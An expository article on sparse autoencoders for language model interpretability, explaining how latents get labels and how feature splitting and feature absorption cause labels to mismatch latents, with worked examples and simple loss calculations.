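# Feature splitting and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

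## How sparse autoencoders work and how their units get labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. People then look at what activates each unit and label it accordingly, for example "legal terms" or "Arabic script". Researchers who study how neural networks compute their outputs turned to SAEs because a network's own units are mostly hard to label.

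Feature splitting and feature absorption are two ways in which the units of an SAE fail to match their labels. In splitting, several narrower units in a larger SAE replace a single unit from a smaller one. In absorption, a unit with a general label does not respond to some of the cases the label covers, because a more specific unit responds to them instead. Both affect how reliably a unit's label predicts when the unit will respond.

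### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the main activation vector has 512 entries.

It would be convenient if each entry, or neuron, stood for one thing. Mostly it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many of them have looked for meaning in directions instead. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a given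 vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence for this hypothesis comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The hypothesis may not cover every concept, however. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses models in which the days of the week lie around a circle, which no single direction captures.

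A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If every concept needed its own direction at right angles to the rest, Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, could represent only 512 concepts, which seems far too few. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present. When concepts are sparse, meaning that each is present in only a few inputs, overlapping concepts rarely occur together, so there is little interference. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

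Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and found that it stored more of them when each was present less often. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

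Shi and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which one feature adds 1 to a number and another subtracts 1. A positive result means the first feature is present, and a negative result means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same result as when neither is present. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, so two features that each appear in one in a hundred inputs occur together in one in ten thousand.

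These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks. SAEs are designed on the assumption that superposition occurs.

### The autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown directions, then with enough vectors one can try to work out what the directions are. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the method as two maps. The first is the encoder and the second the decoder:

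$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The input $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$ to produce $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of the $M$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the corresponding number and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of columns is the dictionary, and its width $M$ is normally much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

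Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has two parts. Its row in the encoder is a template. The more closely $x$ matches the template, the larger the result, and the latent fires if the result is large enough. Its column in the decoder is the direction the latent writes into the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fired. An early version, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), forced the template and the direction to be identical. Lieberum and colleagues start them off identical but let training move them apart, so a latent can write a different direction from the one it responds to.

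Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For $S$ one can take L0, the number of latents active on the input, or L1, the sum of their activation sizes. (With L1 there is a loophole: training could lower the penalty by making the decoder columns longer and the activations smaller. Cunningham and colleagues close it by holding every column at a fixed length.)

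Three designs account for most of the SAEs in this literature:

- An L1 SAE uses the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and adds the L1 penalty to the loss.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets every value below it to zero, and Lieberum and colleagues train theirs with an L0 penalty.

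The method has changed little since. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two equations and the JumpReLU design to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token. At the sparsest setting, roughly one latent in 800 is active.

Training uses only activation vectors, so a low loss shows that a dictionary rebuilds them well with few active latents, but not that any latent matches a concept the model uses. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the properties that the model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which is why the terms are "feature splitting" and "feature absorption" even though the latents are what split and absorb. Gemma Scope contains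 more than 30 million latents, but many of them probably overlap, so this count is a poor guide to how many features the Gemma models have.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, including "cat plus car", which seems wrong. Under the second, only properties that people understand are features, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein model has discovered but no chemist has noticed. They lean towards the third, under which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

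### From latent to label

After training, an SAE's latents have numbers but no labels. To label one, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record where the latent fires and how strongly, and collect passages, traditionally those with the strongest activations. A person or another language model then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.

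In Bricken and colleagues' study, one researcher scored samples from 162 units by hand, without knowing whether each sample came from a latent or an ordinary neuron. For larger numbers of units, the team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the descriptions.

Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to label latents, then tested the labels by asking a model to predict, from the label alone, how strongly the latent would fire on other text. Three labels that all read well had very different correlations between predicted and actual firing. The label describing the letter W and words beginning with it got 0.55, "Legal terms and court case references" got 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11, slightly worse than no label at all.

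Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) apply the procedure at scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record activations over 10 million tokens and, for each latent, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires. They mark the tokens responsible and give the excerpts to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which writes the label. The model is given no excerpts in which the latent doesn't fire. They put the cost at \$200 per million latents. Labels based only on the strongest activations are specific and fit those excerpts well, but they often miss much of what else the latent responds to. When the excerpts cover the whole range of activation strengths, some labels become too broad to be useful.

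Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *SAEVerbalizer* that summarizing a latent's top-activating texts remains a prominent way to label it, but they propose a different method. They insert the latent's decoder direction into a language model's activations and train that model to describe in words what the direction means, without any example texts. Their best version agreed with an existing reference label for 56.1% of 1,000 latents, which were chosen from across the dictionary for having clear labels. Both the reference labels and the training labels came from top-activating texts, so the new method probably shares some of the old one's tendencies.

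### Where a label and a latent part company

A label picks out a set of inputs, everything to which the description applies. A latent picks out a set as well, the inputs on which it fires. Each set is an extension, one of the label and one of the latent, and a perfect label would make the two coincide. Two numbers measure how far they do. Write $A$ for the inputs on which the latent fires and $B$ for the inputs that fit the label:

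$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fit its label, and recall is the share of inputs that fit the label on which the latent fires. Suppose a text has 1,000 words beginning with S, and a latent labeled "starts with S" fires on 800 words, 780 of which begin with S. Its precision is 97.5% and its recall is 78%.

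Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script latent that is precise but misses some Arabic text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The latent fails to fire on examples of "al-", the Arabic prefix for "the", and a second Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues cared more about precision, because unrelated triggers make a neuron polysemantic, and they treated such gaps as rare and usually explained by another latent.

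Recall is harder to measure because someone has to determine which inputs the label applies to without relying on the latent. For Arabic script, a list of characters is mostly enough. For other concepts, researchers often use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations using examples labeled by whether the concept is present. If the probe correctly detects the concept on an input where the latent does not fire, the activations contained the information and the latent missed it.

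A probe does not show whether the model uses that information. Ablation can help test this. Researchers set a latent's activation to zero, run the rest of the model, and measure how its output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the next token whose score fell most was "s", as expected if the model was using the latent's direction to predict endings like the one in "let's".

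Splitting and absorption both involve nested concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call one feature the parent and another its child if the parent is present whenever the child is (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). Every labrador is a dog, so "dog" is the parent and "labrador" is the child. Similarly, the word "short" is a child of "starts with S".

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent in a narrow SAE. For example, a narrow SAE might have a single latent for "math", while a wider SAE trained on the same activations has separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry".

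Feature absorption is a general latent's failure to fire where a specific latent fires and carries the general feature's direction in its own decoder. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that fires on most words beginning with S and does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead and supplies the missing spelling information. In idealized form, the arrangement compares with the expected one like this:

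| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: fires on | every word beginning with S | "short" |
| Expected: writes | "starts with S" | "short" |
| Absorbed: fires on | words beginning with S, except "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed: writes | "starts with S" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

On the word "short", the decoder's output is the sum of the same two directions in both arrangements, so the reconstruction is equally good. The absorbed arrangement uses one active latent instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

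Splitting is fairly easy to spot. Someone who searches the wide SAE's labels for mathematics will find "algebra" and "geometry", and both labels accurately describe their latents. For a task that involves mathematics in general, one can use the two latents together. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting much of a problem.

Absorption doesn't show up in the texts on which a latent fires. A labeler who reads the top texts for the "starts with S" latent sees words beginning with S and labels it accordingly, which is correct for every text shown. The evidence against that label is in inputs on which the latent did not fire, and the procedure never collects those. Adding texts with weaker activations doesn't help, because the latent fired on those too. The top texts for the "short" latent all contain "short", so its label will be "short", with no mention of the first letter.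 Even a label taken directly from the decoder, as in Meng and colleagues' method, could miss the problem, because the "starts with S" latent's decoder direction is still correct and the failure is in its encoder.

It is hard to guess which inputs a latent will miss despite its label, since the exceptions look arbitrary to Chanin and colleagues. Finding them requires listing the inputs that the label covers and checking the latent on each one. A few lines of code can produce the list for first letters, but for a label like "deception", somebody has to decide text by text what belongs on it.

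## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows

Researchers choose the width of an SAE before they train it, and no rule determines the right value. The choice matters because, in the dictionaries researchers have compared, a wider SAE does not simply have more accurate versions of the same latents, and many labels written at one width do not apply at another.

### Early examples

The best-known example of feature splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues, who named the effect. It concerns base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A narrow SAE had one latent for base64 text. A wider one had three, which, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), fire on the letters, on the digits, and on stretches that encode ordinary ASCII characters. A reader has to decode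 the string to see what the third group has in common.

The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues ablated looks like the result of a similar division. It fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. A second latent covers cases like "I'll" and "they'll", and a third covers "don't" and "wouldn't". All three come from one dictionary, so nobody observed a single apostrophe latent dividing. Still, the division makes sense in a model that predicts the next token, since different text follows the apostrophe in each case.

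Wider dictionaries also gain latents that don't come from a split. Leask and colleagues report that in Templeton's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

Some of this is plain arithmetic. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the same sparsity penalty and widths from 768 to 98,304. Dividing the width by the number of latents active per token gives how rarely the average latent fires:

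| Width | Latents active per token | Average latent fires once in | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 22 tokens | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 72 tokens | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 280 tokens | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1,160 tokens | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 2,240 tokens | 1.14 |

The number of active latents hardly changes after the first few increases in dictionary size, so the average latent in the widest SAE fires about a hundred times less often than in the narrowest. The counts alone don't show whether a latent that fires rarely stands for a rare property, such as one chemical element, or for part of a common property. In the second case, a label that names the whole property will have low recall.

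### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a set of units that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one.

The decoder sums the contributions of the active latents, so a latent from another SAE can be added to the sum. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carried information that the narrow SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already represented the latent's information, which the sum now contains twice. They call this a reconstruction latent. It can still replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE, as the three base64 latents could replace the single one.

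Because testing every combination would take too long, Leask and colleagues compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they count a latent from the wide SAE as novel if no decoder direction in the narrow SAE has a similarity of 0.7 or more with it. Most novel latents lowered the error when added to the narrow SAE, and most of the others raised it.

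The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbors in the SAE with 768 latents have a similarity of about 0.3. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents count as novel. Adding them to the smaller SAE cuts its error by almost 10%, which is a little over half of the gap between the two SAEs. A good part of the smaller SAE's error therefore came from features it had no latent for.

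The remaining latents from the wider SAE can be swapped in. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents above the similarity threshold and exchange each linked group as a whole. A swap almost always lowers the number of active latents. It is unclear whether it also improves the reconstruction, because the paper reports an average improvement in one place and a general worsening in another. They could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. The procedure also worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, but they had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

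The 0.7 threshold affects how stitching classifies latents that absorb other features. Suppose the decoder direction of a latent for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one specific to "short" and one for "starts with S". Its similarity to a pure "starts with S" latent is then 0.71. If the part specific to "short" is larger, as seems likely, the similarity drops below 0.7 and the latent counts as novel, even though the narrow SAE already had the "starts with S" part. "Novel" therefore means mostly new, and stitching has no separate category for a latent that adds a new feature and also takes over part of an existing latent's role.

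Leask and colleagues also found latents in the wider SAE that resemble more than one latent in the narrow SAE, so some of the linked groups are not simply one latent dividing into several. In their example of colored shapes, a small dictionary might have three latents for colors and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary's activations are sparser, but "blue" no longer has its own latent. To find every blue shape, one has to identify three latents, one for each shape, and add them up.

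### Taking decoder directions apart

If latents in wide SAEs are often combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from about four meta-latents.

The meta-latents are often interpretable. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland, among others. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

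The letters in the first two lists suggest that the decoder directions of "Einstein" and "rugby" include some spelling information, as one would expect under absorption. The meta-SAE has no data on when latents fire, though, so it can't show whether a general "starts with R" latent fails to fire on "rugby".

To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the meta-latents behind one latent and asked it to pick that latent's label out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. This test is fairly easy, because the four wrong answers came from random latents and a rough match of topic would usually be enough. A second, more informative check showed that the meta-latents are roughly the latents that an ordinary narrow SAE, about as wide as the meta-SAE, learns by itself. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions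 with the most similar ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for its direction. The decomposition also doesn't show that the language model builds Einstein out of these parts. It would look much the same if the model had a dedicated direction for Einstein that lay close to "scientist" and "German" because related concepts lie close together.

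### A split without usable labels

Some narrower latents lack sensible labels, unlike those in the examples so far. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) describe such a case in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model tracks which name came first to find it. This position attribute has only two values.

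They first built a dictionary using labels. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gives one direction per value. To edit an attribute, they removed the direction for one value and added the direction for another. In more than 80% of cases, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a sentence that had the other value. One direction per value is therefore enough to describe and control position.

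SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences did not find those two directions. Makelov and colleagues looked most closely at an attention head that copies the right name into the answer, where the SAE spread position over ten or more latents. Each latent fires on a small group of sentences with the same word order. The groups hardly overlap, and none has a clear meaning. If ten latents divide the sentences of one word order equally among them, each has perfect precision for that order and a recall of 10%.

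Makelov and colleagues found that the position latents resembled each other across random seeds and training datasets more than chance would predict, which suggests that chance in training doesn't explain this. They also got the same effect in a toy model with two clusters of random points. They leave open the possibility that the human concept is a poor fit, since the sparsest description of the activations may not include a two-valued attribute. Even if that is so, someone who searches the labels for "position" will find nothing, and unlike with "algebra" and "geometry", it isn't obvious which latents to add together.

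### How much changes at the same width

SAE training starts from random numbers, so a different seed gives a different dictionary even if nothing else changes. Before attributing a difference between two dictionaries to their widths, one needs to know how much two SAEs of the same width differ.

Published estimates of how many latents recur across SAEs of the same size vary widely. Among the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different models and SAE widths, and perhaps different criteria for counting a latent as shared. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agreed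 better across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents and the same data in the same order, so that only the starting values differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average a latent had a match in about 75% of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference at similar sparsity:

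| SAE type | Latents active per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The L1 SAE is the most repeatable but the least accurate. Longer training improves stability, but about 8% of the latents in the TopK SAE were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

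These figures give a baseline for the stitching results. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, about 6% of latents have no counterpart when the width stays the same, compared with 43% when it doubles from 768 to 1,536, so chance accounts for little of the difference. The comparison would be much less clear for TopK SAEs, because about a quarter of the latents would have no counterpart in a second run at the same width.

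Unstable latents differ systematically from stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of unstable latents' labels, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also does little damage. It hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely they fire.

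Gerasimov and colleagues don't regard unstable latents as noise, however. Taken together, the unstable latents of one SAE span nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. When so many directions share a plane, many different sets of latents can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the starting values determine which set the SAE learns. The experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

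One control used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any latents were stable, yet automatic labels could still score well on the standard test of whether a label picks out the texts on which its latent fires. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model has learned.

### Matching latents by optimal transport

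Cosine similarity with a fixed threshold gives a yes or no answer for each pair of latents. This suits splitting and absorption poorly, because in both, part of one latent corresponds to part of another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what share of one latent corresponds to another. It uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another.

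The material here is activation energy. If $h_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, its energy $e_j$ is the average of $h_j^2$ over a body of text. Dividing by the total for the dictionary gives each latent a weight, $a_j$ in the first dictionary and $b_k$ in the second, and each set of weights adds up to 1. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ has a cost that depends on how well their firing patterns agree:

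$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{jk}), \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\text{average of } h_j h_k}{\sqrt{e_j\, e_k}}$$

The cost is 0 for latents that always fire together in the same proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from $j$ to $k$. Row $j$ sums to $a_j$ and column $k$ sums to $b_k$, so the plan uses all the weight on both sides. The method uses the plan that minimizes the total cost $\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}$ plus a small term that spreads the weight slightly and makes the answer unique. The share of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

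In an idealized split, one parent latent in the first dictionary corresponds to several children in the second. The children never fire together, and between them they cover exactly the parent's activations. The plan then assigns each child its share of the parent's energy, for example 50%, 30% and 20% for the three children of a "math" latent. The values of $\rho$ are the square roots of these shares, about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, so a rule that accepted only pairs with a $\rho$ of at least 0.7 would match the parent to the first child and miss the other two.

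For absorption, Suvorikova and colleagues compare a dictionary that keeps the general and the specific feature apart with one in which the specific latent has taken over. They assume that the two features are always present in the same proportion where they overlap. Suppose the words that "short" stands for hold 10% of the energy of "starts with S". The cheapest plan is:

| Share of this latent's weight | Goes to "starts with S" in the second SAE | Goes to "short" in the second SAE |
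|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" in the first SAE | 90% | 10% |
| "Short" in the first SAE | 0% | 100% |

The last column indicates absorption because one latent receives weight from two latents. In a clean split, each child receives weight only from its parent. Comparing latents pair by pair would be misleading here, because the two "starts with S" latents have a $\rho$ of 0.95 and look like the same latent, which hides the missing tenth.

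The proofs cover only these small cases. In a real dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same weight, and the shares may be harder to interpret. Suvorikova and colleagues have also not yet applied the method to SAEs of different widths. Their experiments compare SAEs of equal width trained with different seeds on four small language models. In one pair, both latents fire on words like "mom" and "dad". The first latent sends 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second's weight. The first looks like a narrower version of the second, although the two SAEs have the same width. The seed can apparently affect which parts of a dictionary are finer and which are coarser.

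In the same experiments, dictionaries differ most in their weakest latents, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues. With widths of 3,072 and 6,144, the weakest latents, which together hold 10% of the energy, account for 28–40% of the transport cost, while the strongest, which hold 50% of the energy, account for 16–29%.

### Two readings of splitting

Many researchers treat splitting as a matter of resolution. A narrow dictionary describes the activations coarsely and a wide one finely, and neither is wrong as long as the labels are accurate. For example, one can add together the separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L found in first-letter tests. On this view, width should be adjusted to the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Their results give some support for this. They tried to predict known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent,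 and found no simple relationship between width and accuracy across eight datasets.

Leask and colleagues also conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic units. Their narrow SAEs lack a latent for "make sure", while their wide ones have a latent for "Einstein" that can be broken down further. Widening the dictionary adds missing latents but also produces more that can be broken down. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this can in principle continue until every data point has its own latent. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist, and suggest looking for them with other methods.

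Braun and colleagues also have evidence on whether the fine distinctions matter to the model. They trained some SAEs in the usual way, to reconstruct the model's activations, and others to preserve its output. As a rough measure of splitting, they computed the similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.166 higher in the usual SAEs. Those SAEs also needed 69 active latents per token, compared with 28 for the output-trained ones, for about the same effect on the model's predictions. Some of the splitting in ordinary SAEs therefore probably reflects patterns in the text that make little difference to what the model does. However, the output-trained SAEs varied a great deal from seed to seed. A version that also had to preserve the activations in later layers was much more repeatable, but its average similarity was only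 0.04 lower than that of the usual SAEs.

The two readings differ most on whether the parts together cover everything the original latent did. If "algebra", "geometry" and the rest cover exactly what "math" covered, splitting only gives the user more latents to search for. The problem is more serious if the parts are combinations like "blue square", or fragments without a meaning like the position latents in GPT-2. And if a few cases now activate only a latent with an unrelated label, combining the latents that look relevant will miss those cases.

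Comparing dictionaries can't show which of these is normal, because neither dictionary is a standard for judging the other. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error carries information that was in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Two dictionaries can also agree and both be wrong. The same training loss pushes both SAEs to leave "short" out of their "starts with S" latents. If both do, the two latents match perfectly by decoder direction, by firing pattern and in the transport plan, even though both labels are wrong about "short".

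## Mathematical arguments that training rewards splitting and absorption

Calculating the loss with and without absorption shows whether training favors it. For two features, this takes a few lines of algebra. There are also proofs for larger dictionaries, but each simplifies the SAE in a different way, so they don't all explain the same thing.

### Two features and two latents

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in the simplest possible hierarchy. The parent feature has direction $w_1$ and the child has direction $w_2$. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. A feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, and the child never appears without the parent. Leaving aside other features, which have latents of their own, an activation vector takes one of three forms:

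- $w_1 + w_2$, with probability $p_{11}$, when both features are present
- $w_1$, with probability $p_{10}$, when only the parent is present
- $0$ the rest of the time

The SAE has one latent for each feature and no biases. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has absorbed:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $w_1 - \delta w_2$ | $w_1$ |
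| Child's latent | $w_2$ | $w_2 + \delta w_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects and reconstructs only its own feature. At $\delta = 1$, the child's latent reconstructs both features, and the parent's latent has encoder weights that cancel its activation when the child is present.

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, with negative values set to zero. When only the parent is present, the parent's latent has activation 1, the child's has 0, and the reconstruction is $w_1$, as it should be. When both are present, the activations are

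$$z_1 = (w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot(w_1 + w_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = w_2\cdot(w_1 + w_2) = 1$$

and the decoder adds up

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2.$$

The terms with $\delta$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can tell the arrangements apart. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone. The expected L1 penalty is therefore

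$$S(\delta) = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so that $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. It falls steadily in between, with slope $-p_{11}$, so even a slight move towards absorption pays. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ affects how much it pays but not whether it does. (Small SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on data with these frequencies did learn the absorbed arrangement.)

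Absorbing a child lowers the penalty by the child's frequency, so absorbing a rare one lowers it very little. If a parent has many children that never occur together, these reductions add up. If the children also cover every occurrence of the parent and the SAE has a latent for each, then under full absorption the parent's latent never fires, and the parent is completely split into its children.

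### Column length and the L0 count

Part of the saving comes from the L1 loophole that a fixed column length closes, because the child's decoder column grows to a length of $\sqrt{2}$ at $\delta = 1$. To hold it at length 1, one divides the child's column by its length, $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and multiplies its encoder row by the same number. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the penalty becomes

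$$S(\delta) = p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

At full absorption this is about 0.271, so the saving shrinks from 0.05 to 0.029. The slope is still negative at every $\delta$, so the penalty is still lowest at $\delta = 1$.

The reason is geometric. When the decoder's columns have length 1, the L1 penalty on an input is the total length of the scaled columns that add up to its reconstruction. Reaching $w_1 + w_2$ by adding $w_1$ and $w_2$ takes a total length of 2, while a single column pointing in that direction needs a length of only 1.41.

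With an L0 penalty, only the number of active latents matters. When both features are present, the parent's latent has activation $1 - \delta$, which is above zero until $\delta$ reaches 1. Up to that point the expected count stays at $2p_{11} + p_{10}$, and then it drops to $p_{11} + p_{10}$:

| $\delta$ | L1, free column lengths | L1, columns of length 1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
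| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers the case with free column lengths. Under L0, full absorption is still the better arrangement, but a small step towards it doesn't lower the L0 count. Training proceeds by small steps, so the L0 count by itself doesn't explain how an SAE would reach full absorption.

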